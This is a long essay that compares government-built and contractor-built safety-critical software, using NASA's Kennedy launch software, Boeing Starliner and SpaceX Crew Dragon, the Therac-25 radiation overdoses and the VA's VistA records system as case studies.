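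By January 2016 the Kennedy project had 2.5 million lines of glue-ware joining nine major products, with almost two years of work to go. When NASA rebuilt the control system for the Hubble Space Telescope, it used about 500,000 lines to join 30 products. Kennedy therefore had roughly 280,000 lines per product, compared with 17,000 for Hubble. The auditors attributed the difference to the Kennedy team's decision to take the best features from several products, much like building a car from parts made for different brands.

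The audit's summary credits "Agency personnel" with the 2.5 million lines of code, but its main text describes the joining code as the work of civil servants and contractors. *Launch sequence software is ready for blast off*, an article in the trade magazine ENR, describes a team of more than 200 people and identifies a manager at Jacobs, an engineering firm, as ultimately responsible for Kennedy's main command and control system. Much like Marshall's software, Kennedy's was built in-house by both civil servants and contractors.

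### What the 2016 audit blamed

Between 2012 and 2016 the estimated cost of SCCS rose 77 percent, from $117.3 million to $207.4 million. The release date for the fully operational version slipped 14 months, from July 2016 to September 2017.

The auditors blamed these problems on how NASA had carried out its decision to combine bought products, or parts of them, and not on government programmers writing the system themselves. NASA's alternatives had been to develop the software in-house or buy an off-the-shelf system. The auditors leaned towards buying, because commercial products had improved greatly in ten years and both firms then flying cargo to the International Space Station used them. But Kennedy had never tried the purely in-house option. Its 1989 project was a joint effort with a contractor, and its 1996 project used commercial products as far as possible. The three projects are therefore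 much stronger evidence about NASA's ability to plan and manage large software work than about whether its own programmers can write it.

The audit severely criticised the programme's management, attributing its reluctance to change course to a "cultural legacy" of over-optimism and of promising too much by a given date. The project had also gone five years without the process rating that NASA's rules required from the earliest stages. NASA requires firms that bid for its software work to hold Level 3 on the same scale. Appraisers had refused the project a rating partly because it had no documented process for assembling new versions of the software.

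Cost and schedule pressure affected functions that mattered for safety. Managers removed so many features early on that Kennedy's operations staff objected, saying the risk for the first launch was no longer acceptable. The programme then found $3.7 million to restore the most important features, and it brought back an indicator that warns operators when a reading is out of date. Without it, operators might have discovered old data late and had to call off a launch or rush to make the vehicle safe.

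Managers still put off other features, including automatic diagnosis of the causes of certain failures. NASA officials believed the system would operate safely without them, but conceded that engineers might react more slowly to unexpected problems and that launches might be delayed.

NASA admitted that it had underestimated the difficulty of joining the products. It also cited a 2013 review by The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, which had found the design generally sound. The auditors accepted that finding, but noted that the review had also recommended a yearly independent check of cost and schedule, which NASA had never carried out. Kennedy's managers argued that switching to a commercial system could delay the work by another year. NASA agreed to an independent assessment, but only after the team had delivered the software for the first launch.

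Taxpayers paid for the overrun through NASA's budget. The public learned the details because an inspector general could examine the project and publish the results. A firm that overran on a fixed-price product would have covered the extra cost itself, but would have had little reason to explain publicly what went wrong.

### The 2020 audit

NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Development of Ground and Flight Application Software for the Artemis Program* (2020) examined the console applications and displays at Kennedy, which run on SCCS much as programs run on an operating system, but did not re-audit SCCS itself. NASA and Jacobs developed the applications and displays together under a cost-plus contract, with project managers from both.

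This time the auditors concluded that NASA had taken appropriate steps. People outside the development team, including staff from NASA's independent verification programme, tested and approved the software. But the work had cost $51 million by October 2019, about $14 million more than planned. The main reason was that the rocket and capsule, which other programmes were developing, were still changing while the team wrote the software. The team had to keep its displays matched to 148,000 identifiers for Orion hardware, many of which changed as the capsule's software developed. NASA and Lockheed Martin also took two years to settle the security arrangements that let Kennedy's engineers work remotely with test equipment in the firm's laboratory.

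### How the ground software performed

NASA called off two Artemis I launch attempts in August and September 2022. Sloss (2023) explains in *EGS Integration Console engineers review Artemis I campaign* that the causes were a misleading temperature sensor on the rocket and then a hydrogen leak, not the ground computers. The ground launch sequencer, which runs the countdown, checks hundreds of measurements against set limits and had capacity to spare.

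The software did make it harder to protect a seal while loading the hydrogen. Engineers wanted to load it more gently, but the automated loading program did not allow for that, and at first they had to bypass parts of the program by hand. After the second attempt they spent about three weeks rewriting the software and procedures, and trained for days on a simulator before testing the changes on the rocket. NASA's control of the system probably helped, since a customer for a finished product might have had to negotiate for the changes.

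NASA also raised the limit on hydrogen concentration around the fuel connection from 4 to 10 percent. Tests from 2011 had indicated that the gas would not burn there below about 16 percent. The change is reasonable if the tests were sound, but it shows that the strictness of an automatic check depends on the limit people set.

During a fuelling rehearsal for Artemis II in February 2026, the sequencer automatically stopped the countdown with about five minutes left because the hydrogen leak rate had jumped (NASA, 2026). Ground teams also lost audio channels several times during the rehearsal. A second rehearsal later that month ran through the final countdown twice, according to Starlust's *NASA successfully concludes second wet dress rehearsal for Artemis II despite hiccups* (2026).

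NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) record a communications problem with the system for destroying a rocket that strays off course, and an odd battery temperature reading on the capsule's escape system. Engineers fixed the communications problem and judged the temperature reading to be an instrument error. The sequencer then ran the countdown from ten minutes to 33 seconds and handed control to the rocket.

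SCCS was late, expensive and short of planned features, but NASA's accounts of the two launches describe no dangerous fault in it. Two launches are weak evidence of safety, because a system that failed on one launch in five would still have a 64 percent chance of two clean launches. The software on the Moon rocket that decides whether to abandon a flight could not act on Artemis I, and no emergency arose on Artemis II.

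## Boeing Starliner and SpaceX Crew Dragon

NASA kept control of the Moon rocket's software but decided to buy crew flights to the International Space Station from private companies. The Shuttle's retirement in 2011 had left American astronauts dependent on Russian capsules. In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing for its Starliner capsule, worth $4.2 billion, and with SpaceX for Crew Dragon, worth $2.6 billion. Crew Dragon has carried astronauts since 2020. Starliner has carried them once, in 2024, and returned to Earth without them. Both firms had the same customer and type of contract, so the contract type alone cannot explain the difference.

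### How NASA buys a flight

Each firm designs, builds and owns its spacecraft, and NASA pays for the flights. NASA sets the requirements, monitors the firm's own checks and certifies the vehicle before regular missions begin. Heiney quotes a NASA official who called this a "shared assurance model", in which the firms "truly own this design" and NASA checks that it meets the requirements, concentrating on the most critical items. NASA mostly has insight into the firms' work and exercises little oversight.

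NASA wanted capsules that could fly a whole mission automatically but let the crew take over. *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise et al., 2020) explains that NASA also ruled out any design in which two failures, two operator errors or one of each could kill or disable someone or destroy the craft.

Boeing paid NASA's Johnson Space Center to run Starliner's mission control, so Dempsey and his co-authors worked on the capsule as NASA flight directors. Boeing was responsible for the flight software, about a million lines of it, but government controllers flew the capsule and maintained the file of instructions that its automatic system followed. United Launch Alliance supplied the Atlas V rocket.

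### An earlier warning from the Air Force

The US Air Force had already seen a move towards insight go wrong. On April 30, 1999, one of its Titan IV rockets launched a Milstar military communications satellite from Cape Canaveral. A Lockheed Martin engineer had typed a constant in the software of the rocket's upper stage as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The error made a filter reduce the measurements of how fast the stage was rolling almost to zero, so the stage could not correct its roll. It tumbled, used up its propellant and left the satellite in a useless orbit. The failure cost more than $1 billion.

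The Air Force's accident board blamed the whole process of developing and testing the software. Another firm had independently checked the program but had not compared the constant with the value the designers intended. Days before launch, engineers at Cape Canaveral noticed that the stage, which should have been measuring the Earth's rotation while it stood on the ground, was reporting too low a roll rate. They asked colleagues in Denver about it, but nobody followed up.

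At the time, the Air Force was cutting staff and moving from oversight to insight, and it had given up some of its old checks before working out what would replace them. The board found that the Air Force had no detailed plan for the change and had not explained to its people what insight required. An inspector doing traditional oversight could also have missed a misplaced decimal point.

### The clock that was 11 hours wrong

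Starliner first flew to orbit on December 20, 2019, with no one aboard. It was supposed to dock with the space station about a day later.

1. The capsule's clock should have taken its time from the Atlas V during the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the moment of liftoff. Because of a coding error, the capsule read the time too early, and its clock ended up about 11 hours ahead.
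2. Most of the capsule's automatic actions waited for other triggers, such as its distance from the station. Only the engine burn that would put it into orbit depended directly on the mission clock. The burn was due about 31 minutes after liftoff.
3. When Starliner separated from the rocket, its software calculated that the time for the burn had passed hours ago, and did not fire the engines.
4. Flight controllers in Houston sent commands for a manual burn, but the radio link kept dropping out. They could not fully synchronise the program that pointed the capsule with the one that fired its engines. The burn began while Starliner was still holding its solar panels towards the Sun, and the thrusters wasted propellant.
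5. Starliner reached a stable orbit without enough propellant left to visit the station. It landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

Boeing and United Launch Alliance had simulated the launch together, but ended each simulation when the capsule left the rocket. John Mulholland, who managed Starliner for Boeing, admitted in Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* that running the test "for a number of minutes longer" would have exposed the error. Boeing had tested the mission in pieces because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. Dempsey and colleagues add that other parts of the software had cross-checks that could catch inconsistent timing, but this part had none. The automatic programs worked correctly but were given the wrong time.

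### The fault that engineers found in orbit

The missed burn prompted Boeing and NASA to look for errors in the rest of the flight, and they found a more dangerous one. Starliner has a crew module, which returns to Earth, and a service module, which carries most of the engines and burns up in the atmosphere. After the two separate, the service module has to fire its thrusters to move away from the crew module.

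The service module's propulsion controller needed two "jet maps", which identify its thrusters and valves. One applied while the service module was joined to the crew module, and the other after they separated. Boeing had based the controller on a design from another programme. SpaceNews reports that the interface documents, which define how the controller connects to the rest of the spacecraft, included only the map for the joined vehicle. If the controller had used that map after separation, the service module could have struck the crew module and damaged its heat shield.

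Boeing had tested this software with an emulator because the real controller was in New Mexico for engine firings, but the emulator did not have the right map either. By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers reran the separation on it, found the problem and sent up a correction about three hours before landing. Paul Hill, a former flight director on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said the fault had "the potential for catastrophic spacecraft failure", according to Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software*.

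Luck played a part, as it had in the Shuttle launch of August 1984, because engineers would have had much less reason to recheck the separation during the flight if the clock had been right. Both faults also arose at a boundary between systems, as some of the Shuttle's worst faults had. One was between Boeing's capsule and another firm's rocket, and the other was between a borrowed controller and the rest of the capsule.

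### The 2020 reviews

A joint team from NASA and Boeing started work in January 2020. NASA gave the team's first findings in a blog post, *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020), and described numerous points at which Boeing's quality processes "either should have or could have uncovered the defects". Douglas Loverro, then head of human spaceflight at NASA, said of possible further errors, "We don't know if we have just two or we have many hundred."

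By March the team had drawn up 61 corrective actions, and GeekWire reports that it had also identified 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing. NASA classed the flight as a "high visibility close call", a label it had used about 24 times since 2004. When the review ended in July, the total had reached 80 recommendations. Burghardt, in *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*, breaks them down:

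| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Process and operations, including wider participation in reviews | 35 |
| Testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight | 21 |
| Software requirements and whether tests cover them | 10 |
| Changes to the flight software | 7 |
| Hardware changes and recording of knowledge, including safety reporting at Boeing | 7 |

Fewer than one in ten of the recommendations concerned the code itself. Most of the rest dealt with how Boeing specified, reviewed and tested its software.

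NASA also reviewed its own conduct. "Our NASA oversight was insufficient—that's obvious," Loverro said. NASA promised to place its own people with Boeing's software team, give more support to the board that approved Boeing's software changes, audit the test scripts, recheck the software controls listed in its hazard reports and improve its independent verification and validation. In effect, NASA moved back towards the arrangement it had used for the Shuttle's software.

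Boeing accepted the full list of actions. Mulholland denied that his team had tried to cut corners and said that it had done "an abundance of testing" but had left gaps in certain areas. By late February 2020 Boeing had audited most of the software and found a few more gaps in testing but no further errors. SpaceWar reported that a senior Boeing executive, when asked by reporters, said he knew of no issues common to Starliner and the 737 MAX, the Boeing airliner whose software had contributed to two fatal crashes. Boeing set aside $410 million in case it had to repeat the flight, which it later did.

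### Why SpaceX fared better

NASA had examined SpaceX more closely than Boeing, although it was paying SpaceX less. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, told reporters in July 2020 that NASA staff had spent more time on SpaceX's methods because they were new to the agency, while Boeing's were familiar from years of work together on the Shuttle and the space station. He conceded that NASA might have spent too little time on Boeing's "more traditional approach" (AP, 2020). NASA had also interviewed SpaceX's staff for a full assessment of the company's safety culture in 2019, but gave Boeing a more limited review that year.

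The two firms also organised their programmers differently. Boeing's software engineers built and tested a product, then delivered it to other teams. BNN Bloomberg reports that SpaceX expected more "ownership" from its developers, who had to make sure their code still worked after other engineers integrated it into a larger system. Kathy Lueders, Loverro's successor, praised the way SpaceX took test results back to the designers and wanted other NASA programmes to do the same.

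This could explain why SpaceX might have caught a mistake like the missing jet map. It doesn't prove that traditional methods are unsafe, because IBM's Shuttle team also kept programmers and verifiers apart and had far better results. Boeing's weakness was incomplete testing of the riskiest moments.

SpaceX also had the advantage of having flown cargo to the station in an earlier Dragon capsule since 2012, so it could find some of its mistakes with no one aboard. This makes the comparison harder to interpret. In 2015 one of those capsules survived the break-up of its rocket but was lost in the ocean because its software had no instructions to open the parachutes after that kind of accident. SpaceX later added those instructions.

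Crew Dragon also had a serious failure. In April 2019, a month after its first uncrewed flight to the station, an explosion destroyed the capsule on the ground while SpaceX was preparing to test its escape system. The fault was in the propulsion system, not the software. SpaceX demonstrated the escape system in flight in January 2020 and launched two astronauts that May.

| | Starliner | Crew Dragon |
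|---|---|---|
| Contract value in 2014 | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| First uncrewed flight to orbit | December 2019, did not reach the station | March 2019, docked |
| First flight with astronauts | June 2024 | May 2020 |
| Crewed missions by June 2026 | 1 | 12 |
| NASA certification for regular crews | Not yet | 2020 |

Under Hart and colleagues' theory, both firms had the same incentive to save money on testing. NASA scrutinized SpaceX more closely than Boeing, which may have made a difference, but two firms are too few to separate the effect of that scrutiny from the effects of SpaceX's methods and experience.

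### The crewed flight of 2024

In August 2021 engineers called off the launch of Boeing's second uncrewed Starliner flight after finding 13 of the capsule's 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut during the countdown. Starliner reached the station in May 2022, although three of its thrusters failed on the way.

Before putting astronauts aboard, NASA and Boeing rehearsed a complete mission in Boeing's software laboratory in Houston, with the operations teams taking part. This closed the testing gap that had let the clock error go undetected. Other problems remained, and in May 2023 Patricia Sanders, who chaired the safety panel, urged NASA to step back and bring in outside experts. The Space Review reports that NASA and Boeing said the next day that they were making good progress and still aimed to launch in July. The flight was delayed by almost another year.

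Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched aboard Starliner on June 5, 2024. As they approached the station, five of the service module's thrusters stopped working, and the capsule temporarily could not fully control its position and orientation. Wilmore had to fly it by hand. The crew and controllers got four of the thrusters working again, and Starliner docked. Helium, which pressurises the propulsion system, was also leaking from seven of the service module's eight manifolds.

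The software determined when to stop using a thruster, but it did not cause these failures. According to *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026), the thrusters had not broken outright. The guidance system stopped using them because the pressure in their combustion chambers had gone outside the software's limits. Heat had partly vaporised the oxidiser on its way to the thrusters and made Teflon seals in the valves bulge out of place, which restricted the flow.

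NASA brought Starliner home without its crew in September 2024, and another thruster failed during the descent. Wilmore and Williams returned on a Crew Dragon in March 2025, after 286 days on a mission that NASA had planned to last 8 to 14 days.

### What investigators found in 2026

NASA published an independent team's report on the flight on February 19, 2026, and declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also covers the loss of Challenger and Columbia. Nobody had been hurt. The investigators blamed both organisations, and Spaceflight Now (2026) lists the root causes they identified:

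- NASA's hands-off approach to the contract limited its insight into Starliner's development.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and it relied on subcontractors without supervising them enough, which left gaps in the testing of its hardware.
- The culture of NASA's commercial crew programme put the success of its suppliers ahead of technical rigour.

The investigators found that NASA's "limited touch acquisition and management posture" had left it without the knowledge to certify a spacecraft for astronauts with confidence, Aerospace America reports. They also found that NASA had applied insight and oversight inconsistently. Boeing had been able to operate the propulsion system outside the limits of its qualification tests, and NASA had approved exceptions to its requirements without fully understanding the hardware.

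Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed flights, including ten in 2019. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that earlier inquiries had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a failure as unexplained, and had sometimes got the immediate cause wrong. The clock error may have contributed to this in 2019, because it made the thrusters fire far more than planned, which gave engineers an obvious explanation for the failures.

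NASA's inspector general reached similar conclusions about the agency's role as customer in June 2026. *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* attributes NASA's early overconfidence in Boeing to the company's long experience in spaceflight and its use of components that had flown before. NASA accepted unrealistic schedules as a result. It also did not use its limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator training, so it never fully analysed the failures in those simulations. A better contract could have given NASA wider rights, but it would still have needed people with the time and knowledge to use them. The auditors warned that staff shortages could continue to hamper NASA's supervision.

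The desire for two suppliers added to the pressure. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), witnesses described a widespread belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. More than 30 scheduled launch attempts had left people tired and anxious to fly. While Wilmore and Williams were in orbit, arguments over how to bring them home deteriorated into "unprofessional conduct". Scientific American reports that staff outside Boeing and the commercial crew programme felt particularly excluded from the discussions.

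NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap. The financial damage was about 100 times the threshold for a Type A mishap, but managers did not declare one, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation. The commercial crew programme at first investigated itself. The inspector general also blamed ambiguities in NASA's reporting rules. "We accepted the vehicle," Isaacman told NASA's staff, and he said the agency bore a considerable part of the responsibility.

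Boeing thanked NASA for the investigation and did not dispute the findings. It said it had made "substantial progress on corrective actions" since the flight and had made significant changes to its culture.

### The case for commercial contracting

Boeing's fixed-price contract protected taxpayers from much of the cost of its mistakes. SpacePolicyOnline's *Still No Date for Starliner's Next Flight* reports that Boeing had absorbed $2 billion in overruns by February 2025. Under a cost-plus contract, NASA would have paid for most or all of that, as it paid for the overruns on Kennedy's launch software.

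The price was not entirely fixed, though. In 2019 NASA's inspector general objected to extra payments that the agency made to Boeing to limit delays, although the inspector general's own summaries put the disputed amount at $187 million in one place and $43 million in another. In 2026 the inspector general questioned a further $127.9 million that NASA had paid for Starliner flights that might never happen. NASA has also spent $17 million to bring forward SpaceX flights meant to cover for Starliner.

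The strongest argument for the arrangement is that NASA hired two firms, so when it decided that Starliner was not safe enough to bring its crew home, it could send Crew Dragon instead. If NASA had relied on a single government-designed capsule with the same fault, it would have had to choose between a risky return and a Russian rescue. Isaacman defended the policy in the same letter that criticised Starliner, writing that "America benefits from competition and redundancy". The investigators noted that the mission had kept the crew safe, though they judged NASA's leaders "overly risk-tolerant", according to Michigan Public (2026).

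Having a second supplier made NASA safer only as long as NASA was willing to reject either one. The wish to keep Boeing in the programme made that harder, and investigators found that it had influenced engineering decisions. NASA can examine a supplier closely without owning its vehicle, as it did with SpaceX, but closer scrutiny requires more skilled staff and reduces the savings from buying a finished service.

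### Starliner's next flight

Starliner's next flight will carry cargo but no crew. In September 2026 NASA and Boeing were aiming for December or January, and by late October the target was January 2027. If that flight goes well, a crewed flight is due in mid-2028, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). Boeing has added insulation and parts that carry heat away from the thrusters, and has changed the software so that the thrusters fire less often. In ground tests, the new design lowered thruster temperatures by about 100°F. The redesigned valves will not fly until the crewed flight.

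NASA plans to retire the space station in 2030, which leaves little time for Starliner to repay the investment. SpaceX also intends to retire Crew Dragon by 2030, and NASA wants an American capsule that can reach the private stations it hopes will follow. If both plans hold, Starliner, now NASA's backup, could be the only one of the two capsules still flying.

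## Therac-25: a radiation machine from a government-owned company

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) was a government-owned company that sold machines to hospitals, whereas Boeing and SpaceX are private firms that sold flights to a government. AECL was a crown corporation, which in Canada means that it operated at arm's length from ministers. Its main business was nuclear reactors, but its medical division built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that destroys tumours with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses.

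No official inquiry followed the accidents. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Nancy Leveson also led the review of the Shuttle's software checkers, and Clark Turner was a lawyer studying for a doctorate in computer science. They worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and had to infer much about how AECL managed its software.

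### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fired electrons at a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed an electron current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did.

A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path. In the electron position, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. In the X-ray position, the beam passes through a target and a filter. A third position holds a mirror and a light that show the operator where the beam will land, and the beam should never be on in that position. The main danger is that the beam runs at the current used for X-rays while the turntable is in the wrong position.

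AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which worked independently of the computer and blocked the beam unless conditions were safe. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and relied on software for many of these checks.

Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. He traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions, which triggered a software fault that the Therac-25 shared. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, but the same fault had killed two people treated with the Therac-25 in Texas.

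### The fault that depended on typing speed

Both Texas patients were at a cancer centre in Tyler, and both needed electrons. The same experienced operator treated them, on March 21 and April 11, 1986. Each time she entered X-rays by mistake, noticed, moved the cursor up and corrected the entry. The software ran several tasks at once, which passed information to each other through shared variables:

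1. When the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, one task recorded that the operator had finished entering data.
2. A second task looked up the settings for X-rays and began adjusting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator changed X-rays to electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up.
4. The second task should have watched for edits throughout. It adjusted several magnets in turn, however, and after the first one it cleared the flag that told it to look. It missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
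5. A third task read the new entry and turned the turntable to the electron position. The software never compared the two settings.
6. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready".

Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two overlapping activities finishes first. Operators became more likely to trigger the fault as they gained practice, since only a quick typist could finish the edit in time.

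The radiation overwhelmed the machine's sensors, so the display showed an underdose. In March, it showed 6 of the 202 units the operator had ordered. The screen also showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The machine had only paused, so the operator could resume treatment with a single key, and she did. The patient was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

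Her reaction was normal among the machine's operators. A therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 low-dose warnings on some days. One operator testified that her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose seemed virtually impossible.

### The counter that returned to zero

The last overdose, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, came from a different fault:

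1. The operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, and then gave the "set" command to move it back.
2. While the machine waited to be ready, the software ran a set-up test several hundred times. Each run added 1 to a variable. Any value except zero told the software to check the turntable's position.
3. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255. Adding 1 to 255 returned it to zero, so on every 256th run the software skipped the check.
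4. The operator's command arrived at exactly that moment. The software turned on the full beam with the mirror still in place.

AECL corrected this fault by setting the variable to a fixed value instead of incrementing it. But Leveson and Turner argue that fixing individual bugs could never have made the machine safe, because complex software always contains another one. They place more blame on the machine's design, which allowed a single software error to kill.

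### One programmer and no allowance for bugs

One person wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, adapting code begun in 1972 for an older machine that produced only X-rays. On the Shuttle, IBM had almost as many people checking the software as writing it. The Therac-25's programmer left little documentation and quit AECL in 1986. When lawyers questioned AECL's employees, none could describe the programmer's education or experience. The quality assurance manager told customers that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

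In 1983 AECL drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The company left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It still estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), a look back after 30 years, contrasts such figures with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. When Leveson wrote, it had lost none covered by the programme. Submarines are a different kind of machine, but the comparison is useful because the Navy is also a government body.

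### Two years of denials

A normal single treatment is about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation that the hospitals used.

| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient | AECL's first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Said the beam could not have failed to spread |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of her cancer in November | Blamed a faulty switch |
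| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown, probably much lower | Needed skin grafts; survived | Said the machine could not have caused the injury |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysed; died five months later | Said an overdose was impossible |
| Tyler, April 1986 | About 25,000 when AECL recreated the fault | Died three weeks later | Could not reproduce the fault until the hospital explained how |
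| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April; already had terminal cancer | Warned users and found the counter fault |

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the Hamilton failure, but they suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. They redesigned that part of the system and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, although AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. Staff at Yakima later wrote that they had ruled out the machine in the first accident there partly because of AECL's safety claim.

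In February 1986 AECL sent Yakima two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then it had investigated the Hamilton case, and the Marietta patient had sued. The Tyler hospital's physicist said that AECL told him the same thing a few weeks later. AECL may not have been lying every time. FDA investigators found that it had no system for following up accident reports, so the people who answered hospitals may not have known what their colleagues knew, though that hardly excuses the company.

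### What the regulators could do

The FDA had not examined the Therac-25's software before AECL sold the machine. AECL only had to show that the Therac-25 was substantially equivalent to a machine already on the market. US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, so the agency relied on reports from a company that denied its machine was at fault. Congressional auditors later estimated that the FDA learned of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving medical devices in hospitals.

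Canada's radiation regulator understood the design's weaknesses earlier. After the Hamilton accident, one of its officials, Gordon Symonds, listed four changes that the machine needed to comply with Canadian law. In November 1985 the regulator told AECL to make the machine shut down completely after a dose-rate malfunction, so that operators could not press a key to continue. It also asked for a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. AECL reduced the number of times an operator could resume from five to three, but did not install the independent check.

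Symonds said that AECL would eventually have had to comply if the later accidents had not changed everyone's priorities. A full shutdown might have spared the first Tyler patient his second dose, and an independent check of the turntable would probably have prevented the last overdose at Yakima. The regulator and the company both belonged to the federal government, but this does not seem to have made the company comply any faster.

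The FDA acted after the Texas health department reported the Tyler accidents. AECL had told hospitals to pry off the cursor key and tape over its switch, without describing the defect or the danger. The FDA rejected that notice, declared the machine defective on May 2, 1986, and demanded a plan to correct it. AECL revised the plan five times over the next year. It ignored one request for a test plan for months. The test results it eventually submitted appeared to show that the correction did not work, because a technician had filled in the form wrongly.

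Hospitals kept treating patients in the meantime, and the second overdose at Yakima occurred before AECL had installed the changes, which its quality assurance manager said would have prevented it. In February 1987, regulators in both countries had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. The regulators allowed exceptions for urgent cases because withdrawing a cancer treatment also puts patients at risk.

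### The hospitals' part

Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, found the first fault. After the second accident, he and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54. He had to practice to type fast enough. Other hospitals had added their own safety devices, and AECL called one in Vancouver redundant.

Users formed a group in 1986 and complained that AECL was not telling them enough. In March 1987 they met AECL and regulators from both countries, and agreed in one day on a prioritized list of changes. AECL refused to release its source code. It said two outside experts had reviewed the software, but it could not name them. The final plan included three hardware changes that users had requested. The hospitals did what NASA's staff were supposed to do for Starliner, but each had only a few physicists, and none had a contractual right to inspect the work.

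The plan restored protection that did not depend on the software. A new circuit shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and a separate sensor tracked the turntable. An outside consultant who inspected the code could not vouch for the parts that controlled beam spreading and energy, so AECL added hardware interlocks for both. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that nobody could be sure that every software error had been found, but that he was confident the new safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

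A 1990 change in US law required hospitals to report serious incidents to both manufacturers and the FDA. The FDA also extended its guidelines to cover software. Leveson wrote in 2017 that the FDA's follow-through had been weak, and that it still put more effort into collecting reports of accidents with these machines than into preventing them. Wears and Leveson wrote in *Safeware* that developers of other medical software, including hospital record systems, often did not use safety-critical engineering methods at all.

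### Whether government ownership mattered

A private manufacturer could have done everything that AECL did. The radiotherapy planning system behind the Panama overdoses came from Multidata, a small firm in St. Louis. MD+DI, a trade publication, reports that 28 patients received excessive radiation, several of them died, and the firm's manufacturing problems went back many years. According to Fornell (2016), the FDA obtained a court-enforced agreement restricting Multidata, found that the firm had broken it, and in 2016 ordered the firm to stop all work on medical devices. These two cases show that a state-owned firm selling on a commercial market can behave like any other vendor, but they are too few to compare public and private ownership.

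The Therac-25 is poor evidence about agencies that write software for their own use, as NASA does at Marshall, because AECL was not a government department. It competed for customers and treated its software as a trade secret.

The government's link to the business was still more than formal ownership. In 1988 the cabinet approved moving the medical business, by then a company called Theratronics, from AECL to another state corporation, and its sale required legislation, the *Nordion and Theratronics Divestiture Authorization Act* (1990). The act also protected the rights of employees who had been paying into the federal public-service pension plan. As the owner, the government could have insisted on keeping the interlocks, but only if someone in government had known that AECL was removing them and understood why that mattered.

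Government ownership did not make AECL more open either. The public learned about the Therac-25 mainly from journalists, lawsuits and two academics, whereas taxpayers learned about Kennedy's launch software from an inspector general. AECL settled at least two of the lawsuits out of court.

Another part of AECL worked differently. Its engineers wrote the shutdown software for a nuclear power plant, and the program received one of the few software safety analyses published in that period. The analysis dates from 1989, so AECL may have learned from the Therac-25. A power company running a reactor may also have demanded more proof than a hospital could.

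## Veterans' patient records, before and after Oracle

The hospitals that bought the Therac-25 depended on a vendor that kept its code secret. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to more than 9 million veterans, employees wrote VistA, the software that holds the department's patient records. Since 2020 the VA has been replacing VistA with a product from Cerner, a company that Oracle bought in 2022. The VA has therefore used both its own staff's software and a contractor's for the same job.

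Doctors use a records system to order drugs, scans and appointments, so a lost order can do as much harm as a wrong dose. Comparing Oracle's system with VistA is somewhat unfair to Oracle, because VistA had decades to mature and nobody examined its early years as closely as investigators have examined its replacement.

### Programmers on the wards

In the late 1970s a small group of VA programmers began writing software inside the department's hospitals, alongside the doctors, nurses and pharmacists who would use it. They wrote in MUMPS, a language that Massachusetts General Hospital had developed for medical records. The VA's central computing office preferred large, centrally run systems and tried to stop the programmers, but the department's leaders officially adopted their work in 1982. Hospitals adapted the programs to their own needs and shared useful additions. In the 1990s the department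 named the collection VistA and gave clinicians a graphical screen for notes, orders and test results.

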